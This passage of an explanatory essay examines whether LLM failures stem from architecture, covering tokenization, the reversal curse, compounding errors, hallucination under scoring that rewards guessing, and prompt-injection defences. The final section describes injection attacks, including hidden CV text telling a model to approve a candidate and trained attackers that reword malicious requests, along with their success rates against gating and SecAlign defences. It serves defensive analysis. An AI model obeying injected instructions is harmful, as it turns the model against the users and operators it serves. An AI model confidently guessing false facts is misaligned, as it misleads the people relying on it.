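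A correct answer about "strawberry" is weak evidence because developers may have trained models on that exact question. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that in November 2025 leading models answered it correctly but failed on slight variations, such as a misspelling with an extra r.

Spelling errors are thus largely an artifact of tokens, but developers have mostly solved them through training rather than dissolved them by switching to bytes. Minixhofer and colleagues wrote at the end of 2025 that every leading model still used tokens. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026) argues that byte-level models move tokenizer design elsewhere rather than eliminate it. For example, developers still have to decide how to group the bytes, and the standard encoding uses more bytes per letter for Hindi than for English.

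### Facts that work in one direction

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) showed that a model trained on "A is B" often can't answer a question that goes from B to A. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) recounts that when the researchers gave a model the description and asked for the name, the right name was no more likely than a random one. GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but struggled to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. The failure affects facts a model has memorised, but if the sentence is in the prompt, the model can usually answer questions in either direction.

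The most obvious possible cause is left-to-right training. A sentence that names Cruise before his mother trains the model to produce her name after his, but doesn't make his name more likely after hers. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found evidence for this in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*. GLM, a model whose training includes filling gaps using the text on both sides, answered about 80 percent of reversed questions, while Llama, which learns from left to right, answered none.

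Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, built LLaDA, a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters. For each training text, they picked a random fraction between 0 and 1, hid that share of the tokens, and trained the model to predict the hidden tokens from the visible ones on either side. To write an answer, LLaDA starts with a row of blanks and guesses them all at once. It keeps the guesses it is most confident about, blanks the rest, and repeats until no blanks are left.

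Nie and colleagues tested it by giving models a line from a Chinese poem and asking for the next line or the previous one.

| Percent correct | Next line | Previous line |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.7 | 34.3 |
| Qwen2.5 | 75.9 | 38.0 |
| LLaDA | 48.8 | 42.4 |

LLaDA did almost as well on the backward task as on the forward one, and Nie and colleagues concluded that it had broken the reversal curse. But its gap was smaller than GPT-4o's and Qwen2.5's mainly because it did much worse than they did on the forward task. Its backward score was only 4 points above Qwen2.5's and 8 above GPT-4o's, and even those differences may be due to the models' different sizes and training data.

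In a later experiment, *DiffER* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) controlled what the model had learned by training LLaDA on about 1,500 facts in the form "A's parent is B". LLaDA then answered "Who is A's parent?" correctly 92 percent of the time, "Who is B's child?" 47 percent of the time, and "Whose parent is B?" 25 percent of the time. The reversal curse persisted despite the change of design, though in a milder form than Berglund and colleagues saw.

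The model also scored only 24 percent on "Whose child is A?", even though that question still goes from A to B. So part of the apparent trouble with direction is trouble with wording, which may affect any model trained on a fact in only one phrasing. He and colleagues tried to repair the model by hiding whole names at once and adding 200 reversed facts and 200 sentences linking "parent" to "child", but the two backward scores rose by only 3 points and 1 point.

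Switching to diffusion has other drawbacks. A left-to-right model can store its calculations for earlier tokens and reuse them, which saves a lot of computation. LLaDA can't, because every token may influence every other. Earlier research had estimated that a diffusion model needs 16 times as much computation as a left-to-right model to predict text equally well. Nie and colleagues think this overstates the extra computation needed in practice, since LLaDA kept up with their own left-to-right models on six tasks with the same training computation.

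The reversal curse can also be reduced while keeping the same model design. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained ordinary models on each text both forwards and backwards, leaving names intact, which greatly improved their answers to reversed questions. As with spelling, changing the data solved much of a problem that people had blamed on the architecture.

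### The argument that long answers must fail

In a debate in March 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, showed a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". (An autoregressive model produces each token from the ones before it.) Suppose each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer somewhere it can't recover from. The chance that an answer of *n* tokens contains no such error is then

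(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

If each token has an independent chance of error *e* = 0.001, an answer of 1,000 tokens is free of errors 37 percent of the time, and one of 5,000 tokens less than 1 percent. In the 1950s, the same calculation suggested that machines with many soldered joints would be hopelessly unreliable.

The calculation assumes that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent, and that the model never corrects itself. Allowing correction changes the result most. If the model catches and repairs 99 percent of its errors, *e* falls to 0.00001 and the 5,000-token answer succeeds 95 percent of the time. If it catches only 90 percent, the answer succeeds 61 percent of the time. Even with 99 percent caught, success still drops to one-half at about 69,000 tokens.

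Tokens also aren't all equally risky. Writing a 1,000-token answer in bytes would make *n* about four times as large and, with *e* fixed at 0.001, would cut the chance of getting the same answer right from 37 percent to 2 percent. Wang and colleagues found that many bytes are almost certain and that most of the uncertainty lies near the boundaries of word-like chunks. So it makes more sense for *n* to count the decisions in an answer than its symbols.

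Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the formula around. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the longest task a model can finish with probability *s* has about

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

steps. For a success rate of one-half, 99 percent accuracy per step gives 69 steps and 99.9 percent gives 693. An improvement that looks tiny on a test of single steps makes the feasible task ten times longer.

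They also tested whether the error rate stays constant. They gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and then named one word at a time. The model only had to look up that word's number and add it to a running total, so the task required no planning or outside knowledge. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first step, but the best of this group, with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes after 15 steps.

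The models became less accurate as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong totals into the record of each model's earlier turns. The more mistakes the record contained, the more new ones the model made, and larger models had the same weakness. Errors were therefore not independent, and these models did worse than LeCun's formula predicts.

Models trained to reason before answering did not have this weakness. Their accuracy on the hundredth step stayed about the same even when every earlier total was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had trained them to produce the right answer instead of continuing the existing pattern. They also start each turn without their earlier reasoning, which may help. When asked to do many steps at once, GPT-5 completed 2,176 with at least 80 percent accuracy, while large models answering without reasoning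 managed no more than six.

Real work is less tidy than adding numbers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Sinha and colleagues cite METR's 2025 finding that this length was doubling every seven months for software tasks. As of late 2026, the strongest agents often finish software tasks that would take a person a day or more. If such a task takes 100,000 tokens, an agent that succeeds half the time can make only about seven fatal, uncorrected errors per million tokens. With one such error per thousand tokens, it would almost never succeed.

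LeCun's conclusion was wrong for these systems, even though they still write one token after another. His formula doesn't depend on the order of writing, so it would apply equally to a diffusion model or a person who had to get *n* steps right without checking any of them. Early models couldn't recover from errors because of the way they answered, but any system that does long work needs to check it.

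A 50 percent success rate is also a low standard for anything dangerous. If errors occur at a constant rate, a system that finishes ten-hour tasks half the time would reach 99 percent reliability only on tasks of about nine minutes.

### What a fair comparison needs

To show that a design feature causes a failure, researchers need two models that differ in that feature and as little else as possible. They should train both on the same text, compare them at equal size and at equal computation, repeat each run, and measure the failure directly.

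Which model performs better can depend on what the comparison holds equal. Wang and colleagues found that byte-level models predicted text better than token-based models with the same number of parameters, but worse than those trained with the same amount of computation. Running a token-based model's layers four times over removed most of its disadvantage at equal size, which suggests that much of the apparent benefit of bytes had come from the extra computation.

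Researchers often compare such models by bits per byte, the amount of information a model needs to encode each byte of text, where lower is better. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows that this measure is also biased, because it favours some tokenizers before any training. An untrained model gives every token the same probability, so it needs log₂ *V* bits to encode each token from a vocabulary of *V* tokens. With 256 single-byte tokens, that is 8 bits per byte. With 65,536 tokens averaging four bytes each, it is 16 bits per token, or 4 bits per byte, half the score of the first model.

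The bias would matter less if a lower score reliably meant a more useful model, but Schaeffer and Koyejo found that scores correlated only weakly with performance on four benchmarks among models that differed mainly in their tokenizers. They also proved that no measure can have three desirable properties at once: giving the true probabilities the best score, giving identical predictions the same score, and scoring all untrained models equally.

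Results from small experiments are noisy. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, reports that at 1.3 billion parameters, changing only the random starting weights or the order of the data can move benchmark accuracy by 2 to 4 points, which is as large as many claimed improvements. Models of that size also fail the simplest two-step reasoning problems, so their scores on reasoning tests don't show which designs are better. He suggests training small models on artificial tasks that each isolate one skill, and giving every design the same minor components. When he removed one such component from Mamba2, an alternative to the transformer, its performance dropped to that of an older design it had seemed to surpass.

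Even a large and real difference between two designs can reverse with scale. Edman and Fraser compared two ways of arranging equal numbers of byte-level and word-level layers. In models of about 100 million parameters, putting most of the word-level layers near the input scored 50.8 on CUTE, and alternating the two kinds scored 12.7. With about four times the parameters and training text, the first design scored 63.4 and the alternating design scored 69.5. A team that stopped after the small experiment would have chosen the design that did worse at the larger scale, and the order could change again in models a thousand times larger.

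## Hallucination: a fault of design, of scoring, or a limit on knowledge

A language model hallucinates when it presents a false statement as fact. For example, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, none in the right season.

Researchers have offered three explanations for answers like these. Some blame the architecture, especially attention and left-to-right generation. Others think the model lacks the information and that no design could supply it. A third group blames scoring, because developers train and test models in ways that reward guessing over admitting ignorance. All three could be partly right, but they imply different results if engineers change the architecture and keep the training data and scoring the same.

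| Explanation | If the architecture changes | What should reduce false answers |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | They become rarer | Replacing the faulty part |
| Limit on knowledge | Little changes for facts missing from the training data | More data, a way to look things up, or declining to answer |
| Scoring | Little changes while guessing still earns points | Penalties for wrong answers |

### Taking attention out

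An architecture can cause errors. In the 1980s and 1990s the dominant language models chose each word from the two words before it. Such a model can't reliably finish "She lost it and was completely out of", because the words "out of" don't show whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. Kalai and colleagues prove that, given equal numbers of sentences about "he" and "she", it will be wrong at least half the time. Models that use the whole sentence don't have this problem, so it was an artifact of the older architecture.

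Attention is suspected of retrieving whatever earlier text is associated with the question, without checking whether that text is true. Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) tested this in *From Architecture to Output* by comparing two model families, Pythia and Mamba. Pythia models use attention, while Mamba models are state-space models, which carry forward a running summary of what they have read instead of looking back at every earlier token. Both families learned from the same text with the same tokenizer, so the researchers could form five pairs of roughly equal size, from about 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

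They first asked the largest pair of models 200 obscure factual questions. Each model got three right, and on 182 questions both gave a false answer. Removing attention made no visible difference to what the models could recall, as the other two explanations predict. But both models did so badly that the test could have missed a modest effect.

The second test was about false statements in the text a model is reading. The researchers placed a false version of each of 111 well-known facts, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia, among unrelated true statements. They varied the length of the text and the position of the false statement, which gave 666 items for each model.

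| Parameters (Pythia / Mamba) | Falsehoods Pythia repeated | Falsehoods Mamba repeated |
|---|---|---|
| 410 million / 370 million | 646 | 427 |
| 1 billion / 790 million | 653 | 542 |
| 1.4 billion / 1.4 billion | 648 | 186 |
| 2.8 billion / 2.8 billion | 650 | 566 |

The table leaves out the smallest pair, which often could not find an answer given in the text. For the larger pairs, Sadi and colleagues checked two simpler explanations of the gap. The first was that Mamba missed the planted line. But when the text gave the true answer, the largest Mamba model found it seven times out of eight on questions it couldn't otherwise answer. The second was that Mamba knew more of the facts to begin with, but the gap remained when they counted only facts that both models in a pair knew. Four attention models from other families also repeated nearly all the falsehoods.

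So a change of architecture does alter one type of error, but the result is narrow. Two worked examples before each item instructed the model to answer only from the text, so a model that repeated "Sydney" was following instructions. The test measures how much a model defers to a text more than how often it makes things up. Mamba's resistance also varied with size in no clear pattern, the two families differ in more than attention, and no model tested had more than about 3 billion parameters. A model that keeps its own answer when the text is wrong may also do so when the text is right, which would be a drawback in a system that looks things up.

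### Replacing the first wrong fact

The other design feature suspected of causing hallucination is left-to-right generation. A model that has named the wrong winner of a prize can't erase the name, so it may go on to invent a career to match. On this view, the model may have learned the right answer and still build on its first mistake.

Sadi and colleagues collected 111 answers in which one of three chat models stated a wrong fact and then built on it. They cut each answer off at the mistake, put in the correct fact, and let the model continue. The share of answers with a further error fell from 92.5 percent to 48.1 percent. The continuations were about as long as before, so shorter answers do not explain the drop.

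The control shows that this isn't good evidence for the trap. When the researchers put in a different wrong fact, it worked just as well as the correct one. It left 61 percent of the continuations free of errors, compared with 55 percent for the correct fact, a difference that could easily be chance. When they asked the original question again in a fresh conversation, the models answered correctly in only 2 of the 111 cases, so the models had not been suppressing the truth, because they didn't know it.

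Writing in order seems to affect how far an error spreads. Sinha and colleagues similarly found that earlier mistakes in a running total led to new ones. But writing in order did not cause the first error in these cases. The questions were all obscure, so a trap might still exist for facts that a model knows well. Also, 72 of the 111 answers came from the smallest of the three models.

### A proof that every model is wrong somewhere

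If missing knowledge is the main cause, it matters whether anyone can supply all of it. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, prove that no computable model can answer every possible question correctly, whatever its architecture or training. Their method, diagonalisation, goes back to the mathematician Georg Cantor. A small version has three models and three yes-or-no questions:

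| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **yes** | no | no |
| Model B | no | **no** | yes |
| Model C | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Truth | no | yes | no |

The bottom row reverses the bold answers on the diagonal. Model A is therefore wrong about question 1, model B about question 2 and model C about question 3. The same construction works for an infinite list of questions and models, including each model at every stage of its training. A second version makes the correct answer to each question differ from the answers of all the models listed up to that point, so each model is wrong about infinitely many questions.

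The proof is sound, but it has little bearing on the errors people complain of. It shows that for any model, one can construct a set of truths the model fails to match, by choosing them to contradict the model. It does not show that real-world facts are like this. A model can also make infinitely many errors without making them often. If it is right about every question of up to a million characters and wrong about all longer ones, it makes infinitely many errors, but a user would be unlikely to see one. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes this kind of reply, as its title indicates.

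The definition matters even more, because Xu and colleagues assume that every question has exactly one correct output and count everything else as hallucination. On that definition, "I don't know" is a hallucination unless it happens to be the correct output. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that doesn't hallucinate in the ordinary sense of the word. It has a calculator and a fixed list of questions with answers, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and it replies "I don't know" to everything else. This system would be of little use, but it would never state a falsehood. Xu and colleagues have ruled out only a model that always answers and is always right.

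### Facts that appear once

Kalai and colleagues offer a more practical limit, an estimate of how often a base model will be wrong before any later training. It applies to arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern, so knowing some of them doesn't help with the rest. Birthdays are the standard example.

Suppose the training text mentions birthdays ten times. Five mentions are of Einstein's, three are of Marie Curie's, and two other people's birthdays appear once each. Two of the ten mentions, or 20 percent, are therefore of a birthday that appears only once. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses this share to estimate the chance that the next mention will be of someone new, which here is about 20 percent.

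A base model will therefore encounter people whose birthdays were not in its training data about 20 percent of the time. It cannot work out those birthdays, and a random date is wrong 364 times in 365. The facts seen once are used only to estimate how often this happens. A model could memorise all of them and still be wrong about the people whose birthdays were missing from the data.

The exact result is that, with at least 99 percent probability,

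error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*.

Here *s* is the share of training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the data, *E* is the number of possible wrong answers, *N* is the number of training examples, and *δ* measures how badly calibrated the model is. With *s* = 0.20, *E* = 364 and *N* = 100 million, the bound is 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015 = 0.18, less *δ*. With a million examples it drops to about 0.08, so the 20 percent figure applies to very large collections of text.

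The bound holds for any learning method, including one that doesn't use attention or predict the next token. As the paper points out, people also produce language one word at a time. By the replacement test, this source of error is structural for models that imitate the distribution of text from a limited sample.

The bound allows an error rate of zero if *δ* is large enough. *δ* is the difference between how often the model gives the answers to which it assigns a fairly high probability, taken as a group, and how often those answers occur in the training text. Pretraining keeps this difference small, since otherwise the model could lower its average penalty just by scaling those probabilities up or down. A model that replied "I don't know" whenever someone asked about a person it hadn't read about would make no errors, but its *δ* would be large because it would give that reply far more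 often than the text does. Pretraining pushes a model away from this behaviour, but later training doesn't have to, so Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models.

An earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, used a potentially misleading definition of fact. *Innovation* (2026) points out that this definition counted a statement as a fact simply because it belonged to the range of documents the model learns from. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating whenever it said something absent from Wikipedia, even if it was true. The 2025 paper separates valid statements from errors and assumes that the training text contains no errors. Real text contains many errors, so real base models should do worse than the bound.

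### Why guessing scores well

Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to stop them from making things up. Kalai and colleagues think hallucination survives this stage because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average and declining earns none, so it should guess however small *p* is. On 1,000 unknown birthdays, random guessing would earn about three points and produce about 997 false statements.

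Their remedy is to announce a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and charge *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. An answer then has an expected score of

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. For a threshold of 75 percent, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2 for this case, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 60 percent sure of its answer should expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it does better to say that it doesn't know.

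| Chance of being right | No penalty | 50% threshold (1 point) | 75% threshold (3 points) | 90% threshold (9 points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Some school exams have long worked like this. In earlier years the American SAT took off marks for wrong answers, for example. Kalai and colleagues want the penalties added to the main tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge, because a separate test of hallucination can't outweigh many others that reward guessing. (Rewarding the wrong thing causes trouble well beyond hallucination.)

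The calculation proves that guessing is the best policy under ordinary grading. It doesn't measure how much of the guessing in released models comes from that incentive. To measure that, developers would have to train the same model under both kinds of grading. A penalty also works only if a model's confidence is roughly accurate. A model that is 90 percent sure of answers that are right 60 percent of the time will keep answering and losing points.

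### Four strong models, four different rates

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, built its AA-Omniscience benchmark around the same complaint, arguing that grading without penalties gives models, and the labs that train them, a reason to attempt every question (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The current version has 3,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Models answer without web search or other tools, and another model grades each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

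The firm's hallucination rate is easy to misread. It is

incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted).

The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer on the questions it fails to answer correctly, so it excludes correct answers. If a model answers 1,800 of the 3,000 questions correctly, gets 600 wrong, answers 100 partially and declines 500, its rate is 600/1,200, or 50 percent, although only 20 percent of its replies were false.

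Four of the strongest models had very different hallucination rates in the autumn of 2026. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November, gives the figure for GPT-6.2 Astra. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 is from the firm's October article on Gemini 4 Carbon, and those for the two Gemini models also appear on the benchmark's page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Effort is a setting for how much computation a model uses before it answers.

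| Model | Developer | Effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | high | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | high | 4% |

A lack of knowledge doesn't explain the high hallucination rates. GPT-6.2 Astra gave more correct answers than any model except Claude Fable 5.2, yet it has the highest rate of the four. A very low rate doesn't require much knowledge either. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis found that MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1 percent. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

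The benchmark's page also gives a net score, in which wrong answers count against right ones and refusals are neutral. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 and Gemini 4 Carbon 54. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, these figures and the hallucination rates together imply how each model did. Out of every 100 questions, Claude Opus 5.5 got about 65 right and 17 wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59 right and 5 wrong, and gave a partial answer or none to the other 37 or so. Which model did better depends on the price of an error:

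| Points per 100 questions, approximately | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing off for a wrong answer | 65 | 59 |
| 1 point off | 48 | 54 |
| 3 points off | 14 | 44 |

The last row shows how much an ordinary accuracy table leaves out. It isn't a forecast, because both models might have answered fewer questions if the instructions had announced a three-point penalty.

So wide a spread suggests that the rate of guessing is neither a fixed property of large language models nor something that follows automatically from how much they know. Developers probably have a good deal of control over it. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate fell from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for its successor GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort, while accuracy rose by 4 points. OpenAI therefore didn't have to give up right answers to get fewer wrong ones.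 (The 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't show that OpenAI's models then got worse, because the firm replaced many of the questions in between and warns against comparing the two versions.)

The spread can't prove that scoring is the cause. The companies don't publish enough about their designs and training to rule out other differences, and the effort settings in the table are not all the same. Each model's rate also covers a different set of questions, the ones it didn't answer correctly. The grading doesn't distinguish a guess from a sincere mistake, such as a false date the model learned from its training text.

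Other measures give very different numbers. Fortune (2026) found from archived copies of OpenAI's launch-day announcement that the company first reported a hallucination rate of 4.2 percent for GPT-6 Astra, then changed it to 2 percent within about three hours. Artificial Analysis reported 51 percent for the same model. A hallucination rate means very little unless the reader knows which questions the tester asked and which denominator the tester used.

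Incentives may already be changing. Artificial Analysis combines its tests into an overall index, which gives accuracy on this benchmark a weight of 10 percent and the hallucination rate 5 percent. A model that has answered 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and 40 incorrectly, and declined the rest, would gain about 0.009 index points by answering one more correctly and lose 0.0125 by answering it incorrectly. Attempting the question is therefore worthwhile only if the model has a better than 59 percent chance of being right. This scoring is much closer to what Kalai and colleagues asked for than to ordinary grading.

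### Missing knowledge, noticing it, and saying so

A false answer of this kind requires three failures in a row: the model lacks the fact, detects that gap too weakly or not at all, and answers anyway. Each failure responds to different changes.

Larger models and more data reduce the gaps in a model's knowledge. Giving the model a search tool largely dissolves the problem for facts that someone has written down where the tool can find them. But the model then depends on what the tool finds, and in tests by Sadi and colleagues, attention models mostly repeated a false line even when they had learned the correct fact. Some knowledge will always be missing, such as a birthday that nobody recorded or the contents of a well-encrypted message, so this part of the problem is structural for any system that people can ask about anything.

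Models already seem partly able to notice gaps in their knowledge. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce, found that the base model was well calibrated, so answers to which it gave a probability of 70 percent were right about 70 percent of the time. After reinforcement learning, these probabilities were a less reliable guide to accuracy. It is less clear whether models can judge themselves as well on obscure facts when they have no list of options to choose from. In a separate evaluation of five open-weight models, Sadi and colleagues found that 77 percent of wrong answers carried no hedge, but this doesn't show whether the models had no doubts or didn't express them.

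Kalai and colleagues propose a way to tell these apart. A tester asks a model the same questions several times, each time announcing a different confidence threshold for answering, such as 50, 75 or 90 percent. A model that can judge its own knowledge will decline more questions as the threshold rises, and a larger share of its remaining answers will be right. A model that is merely overcautious will decline many questions at every threshold, including some it could have answered. A single hallucination rate, such as the 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon, can't distinguish the two.

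Saying "I don't know" is the easiest of the three for developers to change, and the proofs of Xu and Kalai don't rule it out. It counts as a solution rather than a dissolution because the model still lacks the fact. How often a model should admit that it doesn't know depends on the use. Artificial Analysis notes that an attempt that might fail can be worth having in programming, where the user can run the code to check it, while nobody benefits from an invented fact.

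## Prompt injection: whether instructions can be kept apart from data

Prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022, is an attack in which text that an agent reads, such as a line on a web page, contains a command that the agent may carry out. This can do more damage than a language model repeating a false line from the page, which gives its user a wrong answer. Agents that handle email, web pages and shared files routinely read text from strangers, any of whom can attempt an injection.

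David C, of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, illustrates the problem with the example of a recruitment tool. A developer writes a prompt asking a model to assess whether a CV meets a job's requirements, and software adds each candidate's CV to the prompt. One candidate hides text in their CV telling the model to approve it. The recruiter doesn't see this text, but the model may follow it. This is an indirect injection, because the candidate doesn't use the AI system but writes something it will later read. In a direct injection, the user tries to override the developer's instructions.

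### Why the SQL fix has no counterpart

David C argues that parameterised queries stop SQL injection because a database carries out commands but only stores or compares data. A language model uses all of its input in the same way, to predict the next token.

Developers can put markers around the CV and train the model to ignore any instructions between them. This makes the model less likely to follow those instructions, but it still has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. Filters that block known phrases are weaker still, since an attacker can keep rewording a command. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be preventable in the way SQL injection is. His argument is about how current models work, so it leaves open whether a different kind of model could do better.

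### The confused deputy

David C prefers to compare prompt injection to the problem Norm Hardy described in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Hardy told a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler kept statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operating system let it write to any file there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

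The compiler's code did what its programmers intended. The compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and couldn't specify which one it was using for a given file. Checking file names didn't help much, because other files in the directory were also sensitive and some users had good reasons to write there. Hardy's colleagues let programs choose between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

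Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for its statistics file, and the user would supply one for the debugging output. A user who couldn't write to the billing file couldn't supply a capability for it.

David C finds the confused deputy comparison useful because it leads engineers to ask what an attacker could do with the agent's tools, whereas thinking of SQL injection leads them to look for a way to clean the input. Hardy's compiler could be fixed, but David C calls a language model "inherently confusable", so the remaining option is to limit the harm. He recommends dropping a model's privileges to those of the person whose text it is processing, a rule that came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. An assistant reading an email from a stranger would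 then have no access to tools that the stranger shouldn't control.

### What the June 2026 proof establishes

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, tried to turn the argument about a single stream into a theorem. In their model, the input is a trusted text *s* followed by an untrusted text *u*. A shared embedding table converts each token in both texts into a vector, a list of numbers. Some of the model's outputs are control decisions, such as whether to refuse a request, use a tool or save something to memory.

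They define a property called Semantic-Faithful Control. If two untrusted texts *u* and *u*′ mean the same thing, the model must make the same control decisions after reading either one:

control(*s*, *u*) = control(*s*, *u*′).

Putting a harmful request into a different character encoding, for example, must not change a refusal into agreement. The theorem covers systems that process both texts together, have no built-in mechanism to keep them apart, and take their control decisions from that shared processing. The proof has three steps:

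1. **Nobody can perfectly recover a text's origin from its vectors.** If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the best possible guess is wrong with probability ½(1 − *D*). Here *D* is the total variation distance between the two sets of vectors, which is 0 if they are distributed identically and 1 if they never overlap. With *D* = 0.9, the best guess is wrong 5 percent of the time. A word such as "send" has the same starting vector whoever wrote it, so *D* is below 1.
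2. **Untrusted text affects control decisions.** Attention combines information from earlier tokens, and some of it comes from *u*. If none did, the model couldn't use the text at all.
3. **Training can't cover every wording.** There are infinitely many ways to express the same meaning, and training includes a finite number of them. Correct behaviour on those doesn't guarantee correct behaviour on the rest.

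Pant and colleagues conclude that no defence within the shared processing can guarantee the property. The weakest part of step 1 is its assumption that the distributions for instructions and user text also overlap deeper in the model, where the vectors reflect a token's context as well. They compared the two kinds of text at five layers of an 8-billion-parameter model and found the largest difference at layer 8 and a smaller one near the output. But they used a different measure of distance, which doesn't show whether the distributions overlap.

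A larger problem is that the last lines of the proof infer "fails" from "cannot guarantee". Step 3 shows that someone who has tested a finite number of wordings can't be certain about the others, but it doesn't show that any of the others would work as an attack. Sharing an embedding doesn't force a model to fail. A model that refused every request would be useless, but it would always make the same control decision, so it would have the property perfectly despite its shared embedding.

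Semantic-Faithful Control is also different from resistance to injection, since a model that obeyed every injected command, however the attacker worded it, would satisfy the definition. The theorem is best understood as a limit on certification. That still matters to a security engineer, because a well-trained model lacks the guarantee that a parameterised query provides.

The theorem does not apply to designs that process trusted and untrusted text in separate networks, block attention from carrying untrusted text into control decisions, or leave those decisions to an outside program. Pant and colleagues also exempt ASIDE, which marks each token's origin. That seems too generous, because although ASIDE addresses step 1, it still lets untrusted text influence control decisions, and its training is still finite.

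### Separating the two inside the model

ASIDE, which Zverev and colleagues introduced in 2025, marks data by rotating the vector of each of its tokens by 90 degrees. Tokens in instructions keep their usual vectors. In two dimensions, a word with the vector (3, 1) as an instruction would have (−1, 3) as data. An attacker can't write text that undoes the rotation, because software applies it based on where the text came from. The model needs further training to learn what the rotation means.

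In their own tests, Zverev and colleagues found that ASIDE helped models separate instructions from data without reducing their general performance. *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) later adapted ASIDE to a newer model, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS-20B, and the resulting model could hardly use tools. It completed 10 percent of the tasks on AgentDojo, a set of everyday jobs for agents, and almost none on three other agent benchmarks. Three of ASIDE's developers worked on this study, and the team tried several ways of adapting the method. Shilov and colleagues suspect that retraining the whole model on a narrow set of examples caused some of the damage, so the rotation itself may not be the cause.

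Shilov and colleagues' own method changes much less of the model. A transformer has many attention heads, each of which computes how much weight to give each earlier token. The method labels each token as trusted, untrusted or part of the conversation's formatting, and gives each head a set of gates. A gate is a learned number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the attention one kind of token gives to another. With gates of 1 for trusted text and 0.1 for untrusted text, a head that would have split its attention equally between a user's request and an injected command gives the request 1/1.1, or 91 percent, of its attention. Other heads can attend to the untrusted text normally, so the model can still summarise it.

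A 70-billion-parameter model needs only 46,080 of these numbers, and training doesn't change its other weights. Each training example pairs an answer that follows the user with one that follows an injected command, and training rewards the first. SecAlign, a leading defence that the team used for comparison, uses the same kind of examples but adjusts far more of the model.

To test the defences, Shilov and colleagues trained a small model to attack each target by rewriting malicious requests, rewarding it when the target obeyed. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded on InjecAgent, a benchmark of injections against agents. The last column shows results for a commercial OpenAI model.

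| Attack | GPT-OSS-20B | With SecAlign | With gates | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's fixed attacks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Most successful trained attacker | 97 | 85 | 10 | 36 |

The 10 percent figure may be too low. The attacker trained against the gates almost never succeeded, so it had few successes to learn from, and one trained against SecAlign did better. In a separate test, an attacker that could see the model's weights used an attack developed specifically against the gates. It succeeded in half of the cases, though it needed about three times as much computation as it did against the other versions.

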